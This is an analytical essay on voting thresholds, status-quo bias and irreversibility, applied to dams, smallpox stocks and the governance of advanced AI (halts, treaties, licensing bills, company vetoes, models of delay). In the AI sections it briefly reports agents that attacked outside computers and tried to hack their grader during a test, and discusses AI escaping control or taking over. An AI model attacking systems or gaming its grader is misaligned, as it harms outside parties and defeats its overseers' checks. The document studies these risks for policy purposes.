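A supermajority rule makes the problem worse. Suppose 66 of 100 voters know they will gain from a reform. Of the other 34, nine will gain and 25 will lose the same amount, but none of them knows which group they are in, so they all vote against it. Seventy-five people would be glad of the reform afterwards, but it gets only 66 votes and fails under a two-thirds rule.

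This is a strong argument against high thresholds for reforms that voters can repeal. It is much weaker for the dam, where a mistaken approval lasts as well as a mistaken rejection, because voters who find out too late that the dam hurts them can't get the valley back.

The winners could offer to compensate the losers, which in the first example would cost them less than €1 each. But once the reform is in place, the 51 winners have the votes to cancel the payments. Entrenching the compensation, so that cancelling it takes 67 votes, would make the promise more believable and so help the reform pass.

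### Two tests for bias

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status-quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It applies to anything that can be raised or lowered. Someone who thinks a change in either direction would be bad should explain why the present level is the best one, or at least better than those nearby. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status-quo bias.

Suppose the assembly approves dams with 51 votes and somebody proposes to require 67. An opponent of the change would presumably also object to lowering the threshold to 40, and would have a decent reason, because the assembly could then pass two contradictory motions on the same day. Supporters of the proposal should also be asked whether they would lower the threshold to 67 if it were already 75. If they would leave it at 75, their reason for choosing 67 can't be that two thirds matches the stakes.

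The double reversal test adds a scenario in which something outside anyone's control changes the current level. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a chemical in the water supply would make everybody less intelligent. People take a safe, permanent therapy to offset the damage. The chemical later disappears, and the therapy will then leave them more intelligent than they were at the start. Few would want to reverse the therapy, so it is hard to maintain that greater intelligence would have been bad in the first place.

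For the voting threshold, the test might go like this:

1. A member objects to raising the threshold from 51 to 67, and also to lowering it.
2. An error in the electoral map gives the builders' party 16 extra seats until the next election. A dam now needs only 35 supporters from the other seats. The member agrees to a threshold of 67 to cancel this advantage.
3. The next election uses a correct map, so 67 is now a real supermajority. Would the member go back to 51?

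A member who would return the threshold to 51 after it was raised to 67 objects to supermajorities themselves. A member who opposed the increase but would happily keep 67 was probably just attached to the old number, unless changing the rule again would be very difficult.

Smallpox is a harder case for the reversal test. If both laboratories had destroyed their stocks in 1999, would the Assembly now ask one of them to recreate the virus? WHO's recommendations prohibit attempts to produce live virus from its DNA. Someone who wants to keep the virus but would refuse to recreate it has to explain the difference. They might say that recreating it would spread dangerous skills and that the frozen samples include natural strains. That seems reasonable, but it may not justify keeping the virus forever.

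The tests are less useful for the dam itself, because irreversibility is a good answer to the reversal test. Someone who opposes flooding the valley could also oppose draining it decades later without contradiction, since draining it wouldn't bring back the fish.

### When the default deserves its advantage

Bostrom and Ord accept that the process of changing can have drawbacks of its own. In 1955, 83 percent of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right, but Parliament later approved it, and Sweden changed over in 1967. The need for new signs and buses and the danger of confusion were real reasons to hesitate, but the country would face them only once for a lasting benefit. Such drawbacks justify keeping the default only if they outweigh what people would gain over the whole period after the change.

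Unknown risks are another good reason to favour the default. People know roughly what an undammed river does, but a new dam may have effects nobody has thought of. This reason is weaker if the default is changing. A long record of tolerable floods is a less reliable guide to the next 50 years if rainfall is increasing, and nobody has a long record of storing smallpox in a world where laboratories can synthesise it.

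People also plan their lives around existing rules. Families in the valley bought farms there because nobody was allowed to flood it, and mining companies have spent money on exploration expecting a fair hearing. That reliance gives both groups a claim to notice of any change, and perhaps to compensation. It doesn't justify a permanent veto, because then no law that anybody relied on could ever change.

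A preference for the default is bias if it depends only on which option came first. An assembly can reduce this risk by setting the threshold before anyone proposes a particular project, such as a dam, and by describing both options to members without saying which is the default.

### Put the threshold on the option that lasts

The assembly should require the higher threshold for the option that is harder to undo, even if that option is the default. Drafters can identify that option by asking how hard it would be to switch from each option to the other after ten years.

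| Body | What is harder to undo | What now needs broad agreement | Where the higher threshold belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | Mining a site | Rejecting a recommended mine | Approving the mine |
| CCAMLR | Fishing that damages the ecosystem for decades | Creating a reserve | Opening an area that might not recover |
| World Health Assembly | Destroying the stocks, or letting the virus escape | Setting a date for destruction | Unclear, because both sides risk a lasting loss |

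At the Seabed Authority, this would reverse the present rule. A mine would need 24 of the 36 Council votes, and the Council's silence would count as refusal. Thirteen states could then block a sound mine, but the Council could approve it later with better data, and the nodules would still be there. CCAMLR could let a simple majority close an area for a fixed period while scientists study it, and require a larger majority to open areas where damage might last. States could still opt out, so this would work only if the main fishing nations accepted the new procedure.

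Sometimes both options are irreversible, as when the dam would wipe out the fish and refusing it would leave people to drown. The assembly should then look for a third option that postpones both losses, such as flood walls or a temporary evacuation plan. If there isn't one, irreversibility alone doesn't justify a higher threshold for either option, and the assembly has to compare how large and how likely the two losses are. If independent evidence shows that one option is clearly more dangerous, that can still justify requiring a supermajority for it. Otherwise, members should choose by simple majority on a fixed date, because a higher threshold for either option would leave the outcome to whoever set the default.

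For smallpox, the Assembly could decide separately on whether to allow research and whether to keep the virus. Permission to experiment with live virus would lapse every five years unless a majority renewed it for named projects. If it lapsed, the samples would stay frozen and under inspection until the Assembly voted, within a year, on whether to keep or destroy them. A failure to agree would then stop the experiments, which scientists can restart, but would not by itself destroy the virus or keep it indefinitely. The plan would still require the United States and Russia to give access to their samples.

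## How could such rules apply to decisions about advanced AI?

The World Health Assembly knows who holds the smallpox virus and which act could not be undone. Neither is clear for advanced AI. Companies in several countries are building increasingly capable systems, and some aim for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Experts disagree about which steps toward it could not be undone.

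### Four decisions that may be final

Training a model is usually reversible because its developer can delete it, but the developer could no longer do so if the model escaped first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction.

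An AI system can be dangerous before its company releases it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test and tried to hack the program that graded them. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Nobody knows how much training would produce a system that could escape control, or how likely disaster would then be. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

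Publishing a model's weights is easier to classify as irreversible. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. Once they are public, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model, and the company can't recall the copies. How much harm follows is uncertain. Another release adds little danger if a rival has already published an equally capable model, and outsiders can use the weights to find flaws. But people may later make the model more dangerous with methods that didn't exist when the company judged it safe.

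Governments and companies could also hand critical powers to AI, such as control of weapons, power grids or the research that produces the next AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems once those systems can fully build their own successors. Like the Enabling Act, such a handover could be politically irreversible, but it rarely happens in one decision. An agency that gives AI one more task each month can reverse each step only until the staff who knew how to do the work have left. Each step may look too small to need a special vote, so a rule would have to set a measurable limit, such as a minimum number of people able to run the power grid by hand.

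The fourth decision is lifting a halt on training the most advanced AI. Governments could later reimpose the halt, but they couldn't erase what researchers had learned in the meantime. Allowing one supervised project would be much easier to reverse than allowing a general return to training. Keeping the halt may also have lasting harms, including the loss of benefits people would otherwise have had.

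### Who would vote, and on what?

If the option that is harder to undo should require the higher threshold, these four steps should usually need broad agreement. Existing proposals only partly follow that rule.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This sensibly separates whether the technology is safe from whether people want it. But the statement doesn't say how many scientists would have to agree or who would decide whether the public does. If 80 percent of experts thought superintelligence was safe, supporters and opponents of the ban could argue for years about whether that was enough. The experts might also all be relying on the same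 tests, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of safety. The statement is only a few lines long and was written to attract signatures, so it can't settle these questions, but a treaty based on it would have to settle them.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A majority of two members is two, so each country could block any decision unless one had extra votes.

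That is a strong protection against lifting the halt too early, but it works less well when the halt needs tightening. As algorithms and data improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so the council may have to lower the limits just to keep capabilities where they are. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow this progress. But if both governments must agree to lower the limits, either can weaken the halt by doing nothing.

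Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that countries build AGI jointly instead of halting its development. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would share the project, with votes based on investment. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

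The requirement that founders agree matters more than the two-thirds vote. The other eight founders together have only 15 percent of the equity, far too little to block a decision by voting share, but any four founders can block a major decision by refusing to agree. The draft treaty appended to the proposal omits this requirement. Under the draft, companies may buy part of the 23 percent of equity on offer but can't vote. If they bought all of it and their shares weren't counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so a rule meant to restrain the United States would let it decide on its own to release a model's weights.

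The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes to approve the safety policy that governs development, but it does not list starting a training run as a major decision. It does list enforcing the treaty, which therefore also needs two thirds of the votes. As a result, countries with just over a third of the votes could block a precaution such as acting against a member that was secretly training a dangerous system.

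Forethought also wants the project's data centres to have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use if the United States tried to seize the project. If any one government could use them alone, each would have a nearly absolute veto over running the system. With nine holders, false alarms would be fairly common, but they may be tolerable because the founders can restart a data centre afterwards.

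In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes instead that one or more companies build AGI under safety rules set by a government, with shares open to investors around the world. Bostrom considers this more practical than an international project, partly because it builds on existing institutions. But shareholders collect the profits if the project succeeds, while people who own no shares are just as exposed if it fails. Forethought's weighted votes have a milder form of the same problem, since a country's exposure to extinction doesn't depend on how much it invested.

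| Proposal | Who decides | What it takes to go ahead | Default | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, by no set procedure | Broad consensus and strong public support | The ban stays | None |
| Scher and colleagues | A council, at first the United States and China | Both governments, if their votes are equal | The halt stays, but may weaken | No body above the council |
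| Forethought | Countries, by investment | Two thirds of votes and of founders for major decisions | No deployment or release of weights | None, but a major decision can amend the treaty |
| Bostrom | Company boards and shareholders | Ordinary company decisions, within government rules | Development continues | Government regulation |

### A licence is not a vote

American legislators have taken another approach, without votes on particular models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

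Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

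A regulator deciding whether to grant a licence applies a standard to evidence, so there is no voting threshold to set. A legislator can vote no, and a mayor can veto a dam, without giving a reason, but a regulator normally has to give one, and the company can challenge it in court. Licensing still determines what happens if the regulator does nothing: a model that needs approval stays unreleased, whereas one that the government merely has the power to block goes on sale.

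A licence to release a model would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents, which attacked during a test. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would examine models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers make the Act the only one of the three bills to deal directly with the gradual handover of research to AI.

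All three share the weakness of depending heavily on a few officials. The president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary at any time, and the secretary may be under pressure to approve whatever keeps the country ahead. Congress could give the decision to a board of five and require four votes for approval, but a second source of evidence would probably help more. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to test models, while SAFE relies on government evaluators. A law could require both, provided that they ran different tests.

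States could add further checks. A Senate draft from September would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but none of the three newer bills would override stricter state laws. The sponsors of SAFE call it a floor and not a ceiling, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under these bills, a state could refuse to allow within its own borders what the federal government had approved.

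Amodei has asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace development as a whole (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The wait works like Ekeli's delaying veto, except that it applies automatically. It gives evaluators time to find a problem, but it is useful only if somebody can then stop the project.

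Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic's chief executive is the wrong person to decide the pace of AI development because the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a strong objection to letting companies regulate themselves, but a weaker one to a law that binds Anthropic and everyone else. The leading company may still try to shape such a law in its favour.

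### Vetoes inside companies

Some companies have built checks into their own governance. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors and eventually a majority. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees do not vote on models, so they influence any one training run only indirectly.

The trust is also partly entrenched. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic included this override because the design was experimental and might need correcting. But the override belongs to the investors whose commercial interests the trust is supposed to balance.

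OpenAI has a more direct check. A safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a model's release, a power it kept when the company restructured in October 2025. Like the MONITOR licence, this power does not protect against an accident during testing.

### When the others carry on

A company's internal veto binds only that company, and a national law binds only the developers within its reach. If an assembly refuses to build a dam, the valley is not flooded, but if a country refuses to allow a dangerous training run, a developer elsewhere may carry out a similar one. Development then continues by default among those who are not bound, which undermines most of the case for making approval difficult.

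In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so it is unclear whether these delays would matter.

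Suppose the leading developer would run a 4 percent risk of existential loss. If a national veto stops it, a less careful rival reaches the same point six months later with a 6 percent risk, so the veto raises the risk. But the delay might lead to an international agreement. If an agreement would cut the risk to 1 percent, the veto lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of getting one is above 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and if the rival is the more careful of the two, the veto lowers the risk even without an agreement.

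Each developer can believe that its rivals are the careless ones. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has said he is taking part in the race because it would happen anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also induces others to race. Moldovanu and Rosar's voters chose LEAVE early for a similar reason, because they expected a later majority to choose it anyway. A national threshold can't remove that expectation in the case of AI, because another country would make the later decision.

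Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that other measures can slow China down. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. So the race to build AI first is an argument against a veto that lasts longer than the lead, but a much weaker one against a wait of 60 or 90 days. It is also a weak argument against domestic rules on weapons or power grids, because a country can protect itself from its own mistakes in these areas whatever other countries do.

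A treaty could bind the rivals too, but a consensus rule may prevent it from taking effect. Suppose ten states could host a dangerous project, and a halt takes effect only if all ten sign. If each is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 35 percent. Development continues until they do. Requiring consensus to lift an existing halt has the opposite effect, since any one state can then keep the halt in force.

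This suggests letting a few states start a halt and requiring many to end it. Scher and colleagues' agreement would begin with two countries. They would offer others security and access to AI for joining, and pressure reluctant ones, with sanctions if necessary. Forethought's proposal also doesn't require every country to agree first. Countries outside the project that agree not to train frontier models would get a share of the equity and cheap access to AI, and those that refuse would be cut off from AI-related trade.

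But a state may refuse to join a halt that it can never vote to end, as the bargaining over the Ross Sea reserve showed. A state that leaves the treaty also escapes the consensus rule. Forethought acknowledges that its project is less likely than one led by the United Nations to include China, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict. If China stayed out, the founders would be voting during a race and would have a strong incentive to approve each step quickly.

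### Verification, emergency powers and time limits

A government that can't see whether its rivals have stopped has good reason to carry on. Scher and colleagues propose checking by tracking AI chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Under their plan, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones.

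Chips are not easy to track, however. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he was unaware a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips, and research on algorithms would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring is likely to become harder the longer governments wait.

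The two international plans also set very different thresholds for training runs. The draft treaty from Forethought requires approval only for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need no approval under the Forethought treaty but would seriously violate the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, although the project could later change the 10²⁷ FLOP limit.

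Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access inside companies as employees, like some supervisors have at banks, and Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that Anthropic's call didn't seem genuine. Each company's sincerity would matter less if evaluators could confirm that all of them had slowed down.

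Emergency powers can work faster than any vote. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue halting orders almost immediately, and a House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Letting one official do this is reasonable because a company can usually switch a model back on. Congress could make each order lapse after 30 days unless an independent panel confirmed it, so that the power would be harder to use against a company the government dislikes. But such an order can't recall published weights or shut down a data centre abroad.

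Most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the act in December 2026, these measures would have started in mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm could take over the internet.

Time limits can make a halt or a joint project easier to accept, but the parties need to know what happens when the limit expires. Forethought's project would be an interim arrangement, which its members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This avoids fixing the rules before anyone understands the technology. But the members might then negotiate the permanent rules after one of them had gained control of AGI, when the others would have little to bargain with. They would do better to agree beforehand that the founders' blocking power continues until they adopt a replacement.

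If a halt had a fixed end date, developers could stockpile chips and prepare to resume as soon as it ended. Regular reviews would avoid this if the halt stayed in force until a supermajority voted to lift it. A country that stops alone could instead vote again every six months, about as long as Scher and colleagues expected an American pause to last. By then its legislature would know whether its rivals had also stopped. If they hadn't, it would have to compare the danger of its own project with that of theirs.

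## What would be lost if these rules blocked beneficial AI?

While a halt lasts, people go without whatever good the blocked systems would have done. How much they lose depends on what the rule covers. Existing AI brings large benefits, and a rule aimed at more dangerous systems could preserve them.

### Benefits that a narrow rule can spare

More than 600 scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and they spend a lot of time checking AI output. Hall (2026) writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps them less in the laboratory.

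AI has also benefited software by speeding up formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)), so they don't rule out every flaw. Part of the benefit is protection against a risk AI creates, because AI also makes bugs easy to find and exploit.

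A ban on training or releasing more capable models need not affect any of this, but a loosely worded one might. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialised models, such as those that predict the structure of proteins, about as much as they use coding assistants. A definition of "advanced AI" that included those models would set researchers back a great deal and might not make anyone safer.

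Other benefits do depend on better systems. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions to examine how AI could speed up discovery. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, current AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours needed for a new piece of research, with a median of 38 percent. If scientists spent the freed time on further research, a 38 percent saving would raise their output by about 60 percent. Full automation could raise it as much as 16-fold, and a halt would postpone most of the difference between those two gains.

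The largest hopes for AI are medical. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want researchers to also ask how to speed up drug testing, since clinical trials take years. Such bottlenecks affect how much patients would lose from a halt. If a cure needs two years of AI research and then eight years of trials, starting the research a year late delays the cure by a year. But if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, they can spend that year testing the backlog, and patients lose much less.

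### A year's delay, counted in lives

The usual reply to these worries is that people can still get a delayed benefit later. If governments refuse a system in 2027 and approve it in 2030, people get safer software three years late, which is a limited loss except for anyone who dies in the meantime.

Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths from the day of its release, a year's delay would result in about 6.2 million more deaths, or 0.075 percent of the population. Extinction would kill everyone, so cutting its probability by 0.075 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. If we count only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

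Whether a year can achieve this depends on the initial risk. Suppose each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 4 percent, the first year removes 0.4 points, more than five times the break-even figure. If it starts at 0.5 percent, the first year removes only 0.05 points, and more people die because of the delay than are saved by it. Starting from 4 percent, each further year of waiting would save more lives than it lost for about 16 years, until the risk was down to 0.75 percent. By then, nearly 100 million people whom AI could have saved would have died. If nobody used the time to make AI safer, the risk would be no lower despite those deaths.

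The break-even figure depends on the share of deaths that AI would prevent and on what we count. The table gives the reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify a year's delay.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Counting lives | Counting life-years | Counting lives, with 100 future people for each one alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.0019 | 0.00007 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
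| 50% | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.004 |

The life-years column assumes that each person AI saves would live another ten years, since most people who die are old. The average person alive today has 40 years left, so each death from extinction would lose four times as many years, and the break-even figure falls to a quarter of what it is when counting deaths. If AI could stop ageing, someone who died waiting for it would lose as many years as anybody else. With nearly all deaths preventable, the break-even figure would then be about 0.75 points.

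Counting future generations lowers the figure much further, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, whereas a delay would do them little harm. The figure stays above zero because waiting also leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that good AI might reduce. If those dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points a year and AI would remove it, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least that much to be worthwhile. In the last column, this risk matters far more than the deaths during the delay, unless AI would prevent a very large share of those deaths.

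### Why the models of delay disagree

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, and each year of use carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. One more year of AI therefore adds a tenth of a year's income, but brings an expected loss of 1 percent of the value of a year of life. Running it is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual income, and at first they value it at six times.

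As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and they value life more highly relative to income, so at some point the society should stop running AI. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses value. If every doubling of income adds as much satisfaction as the last, the society should run AI for 40 years. Incomes would then grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies during that time. If every doubling adds only half as much as the last, it should stop in under five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, it should never start in either case.

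A pause achieves nothing in this version because the annual risk never changes. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that a pause can make AI safer. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best in cases where the original results had shown none.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that may turn out to be harmful, in an economy with many sectors. People learn about the danger over time, but it may be hard for a sector to abandon the technology after adopting it. The best plan is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as the evidence improves. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly because others bear part of the damage.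 Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

Bostrom's paper favors much more haste. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and counts only people alive now. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 percent.

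The 97 percent figure means only that such a gamble raises the average, not that it is acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. Later versions of the model account for this reluctance and for the chance that safety research will lower the risk. In these versions, the best choice is usually to wait a few months or years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of only 8.1 months in the basic model, or 2.6 years with a 3 percent discount on future years.

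These short waits depend heavily on one simplification. To give people 40 more years on average, the model sets their death rate at 2.5 percent a year from the start. But the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only 0.75 percent of the population a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. If we put 0.75 percent into Bostrom's basic formula, the 8.1-month wait becomes about 11 years. Raising the rate to 0.9 percent to allow for people growing older during the wait still gives almost ten years.

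| Model | What AI offers | What waiting achieves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, simplest version | 10 percent growth, at a 1 percent annual risk | Nothing | Use AI for 40 years or for under five, depending on how fast money loses its appeal |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Higher productivity, with unknown dangers | Evidence about the dangers | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |
| Bostrom | About 1,400 years of life for people alive today | A lower risk at launch | Usually a short wait |

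Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI will give people. Extra income is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, so it can't justify much risk of death. Extra life keeps more of its value, and Bostrom reports that far more risk is also acceptable in Jones's model once AI reduces mortality. Whether future generations count matters just as much. Bostrom included them in his 2003 paper, so he argued that even very long delays could be right if they lowered existential risk, but his new paper leaves them out.

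In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for acceleration in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replies that the interests of existing people may be only one component of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the analysis, but it also means that nobody should use it to choose a launch date.

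### When to wait

Bostrom advises moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing briefly before launch. Researchers can learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors, so a month of safety work should achieve the most then. In his models, using test results to decide whether to launch or keep working does better than any fixed launch date. For a voting rule, this would mean applying the high threshold to the launch and ordinary rules to earlier steps.

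The weakness of this plan is that the model includes the risk from AI only at launch. A threshold for launch alone would have applied too late for OpenAI's agents, which attacked during a test.

A badly designed pause can also do harm beyond delay. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a halt, so that lifting it leads to a sudden jump in capabilities. A halt that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when they need it. A brief halt could also become a permanent ban. The benefits would then never reach anyone, including people not yet born, and the usual reply that a pause only delays them would no longer hold.

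### How strict should a test be?

The best measurements of the harm done by excessive caution come from drug approval. The conventional standard in clinical trials gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A stricter standard keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more that work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weigh the two errors by the harm each disease does and calculate which standard would harm patients least.

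If pancreatic cancer is treated as a terminal illness without existing therapies, the best standard would let 27.9 percent of useless drugs pass, about 11 times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5 percent is too loose. A trial that would miss 20 percent of the drugs that work under the usual standard would miss only about 1 percent of them under the looser one. Someone who will die soon anyway may accept more useless drugs in exchange for missing fewer that work. The reasoning is the same as for the threshold L/(G + L), applied to evidence instead of votes.

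UCLA Anderson Review similarly argues for flexibility, so that seriously ill people who have run out of treatments can try drugs that newly diagnosed patients might find too risky. This supports different standards for different uses of AI. A system that could copy itself out of a laboratory should face a high standard, while a program that proposes drugs for pancreatic cancer could face a low one, since a trial will test the drugs before many patients take them.

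The comparison with drug regulation helps much less with superintelligence. A regulator can set different standards for pancreatic and prostate cancer drugs, but superintelligence would launch on the same date for everyone, whether dying or healthy. Patients can also refuse a drug, and regulators can withdraw a harmful one, but neither would be possible after an existential loss.

### Who pays for a refusal, and who profits

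FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration has a reason to be too strict. Newspapers can name some of the victims if it approves a bad drug, but if it delays a good one, people die without anyone knowing that the drug would have saved them, in what the paper calls "an invisible graveyard". The victims of a refusal are harder to see, but the prostate cancer result shows that this pressure doesn't make every standard too strict.

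Fear of blame may make officials too strict about small harms from AI and too lax about existential ones. It encourages them to block a medical chatbot that might harm a few patients, because the public would hear about those cases. It gives them less reason to guard against an existential catastrophe, since nobody would be left to hold an inquiry.

Delay also affects people unequally. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. If lifting a halt takes two thirds of an assembly of 100, 34 healthy members who can wait are enough to keep it. Twenty years later those members may want the halt lifted, but a new group of healthy members may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about an international body with broad power over the timing. A submajority rule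 would give some protection to people who can't wait. For example, it could let a fifth of the members force a public vote each year on whether to exempt a particular medical use.

Other people profit when a new technology is blocked. Gans (2024) observes that economists have usually worried that new technology spreads too slowly, and established businesses have an interest in slowing it. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, although these cars are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when the aim becomes preserving the status quo.

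A high threshold makes this kind of obstruction easier. Suppose 20 of the 100 members in an assembly reliably vote with the legal profession. They need 30 allies to stop an AI adviser under simple majority rule, but only 14 under a two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule can also protect the sales of an AI company that already has a powerful model on the market, if every rival's model needs 67 votes.

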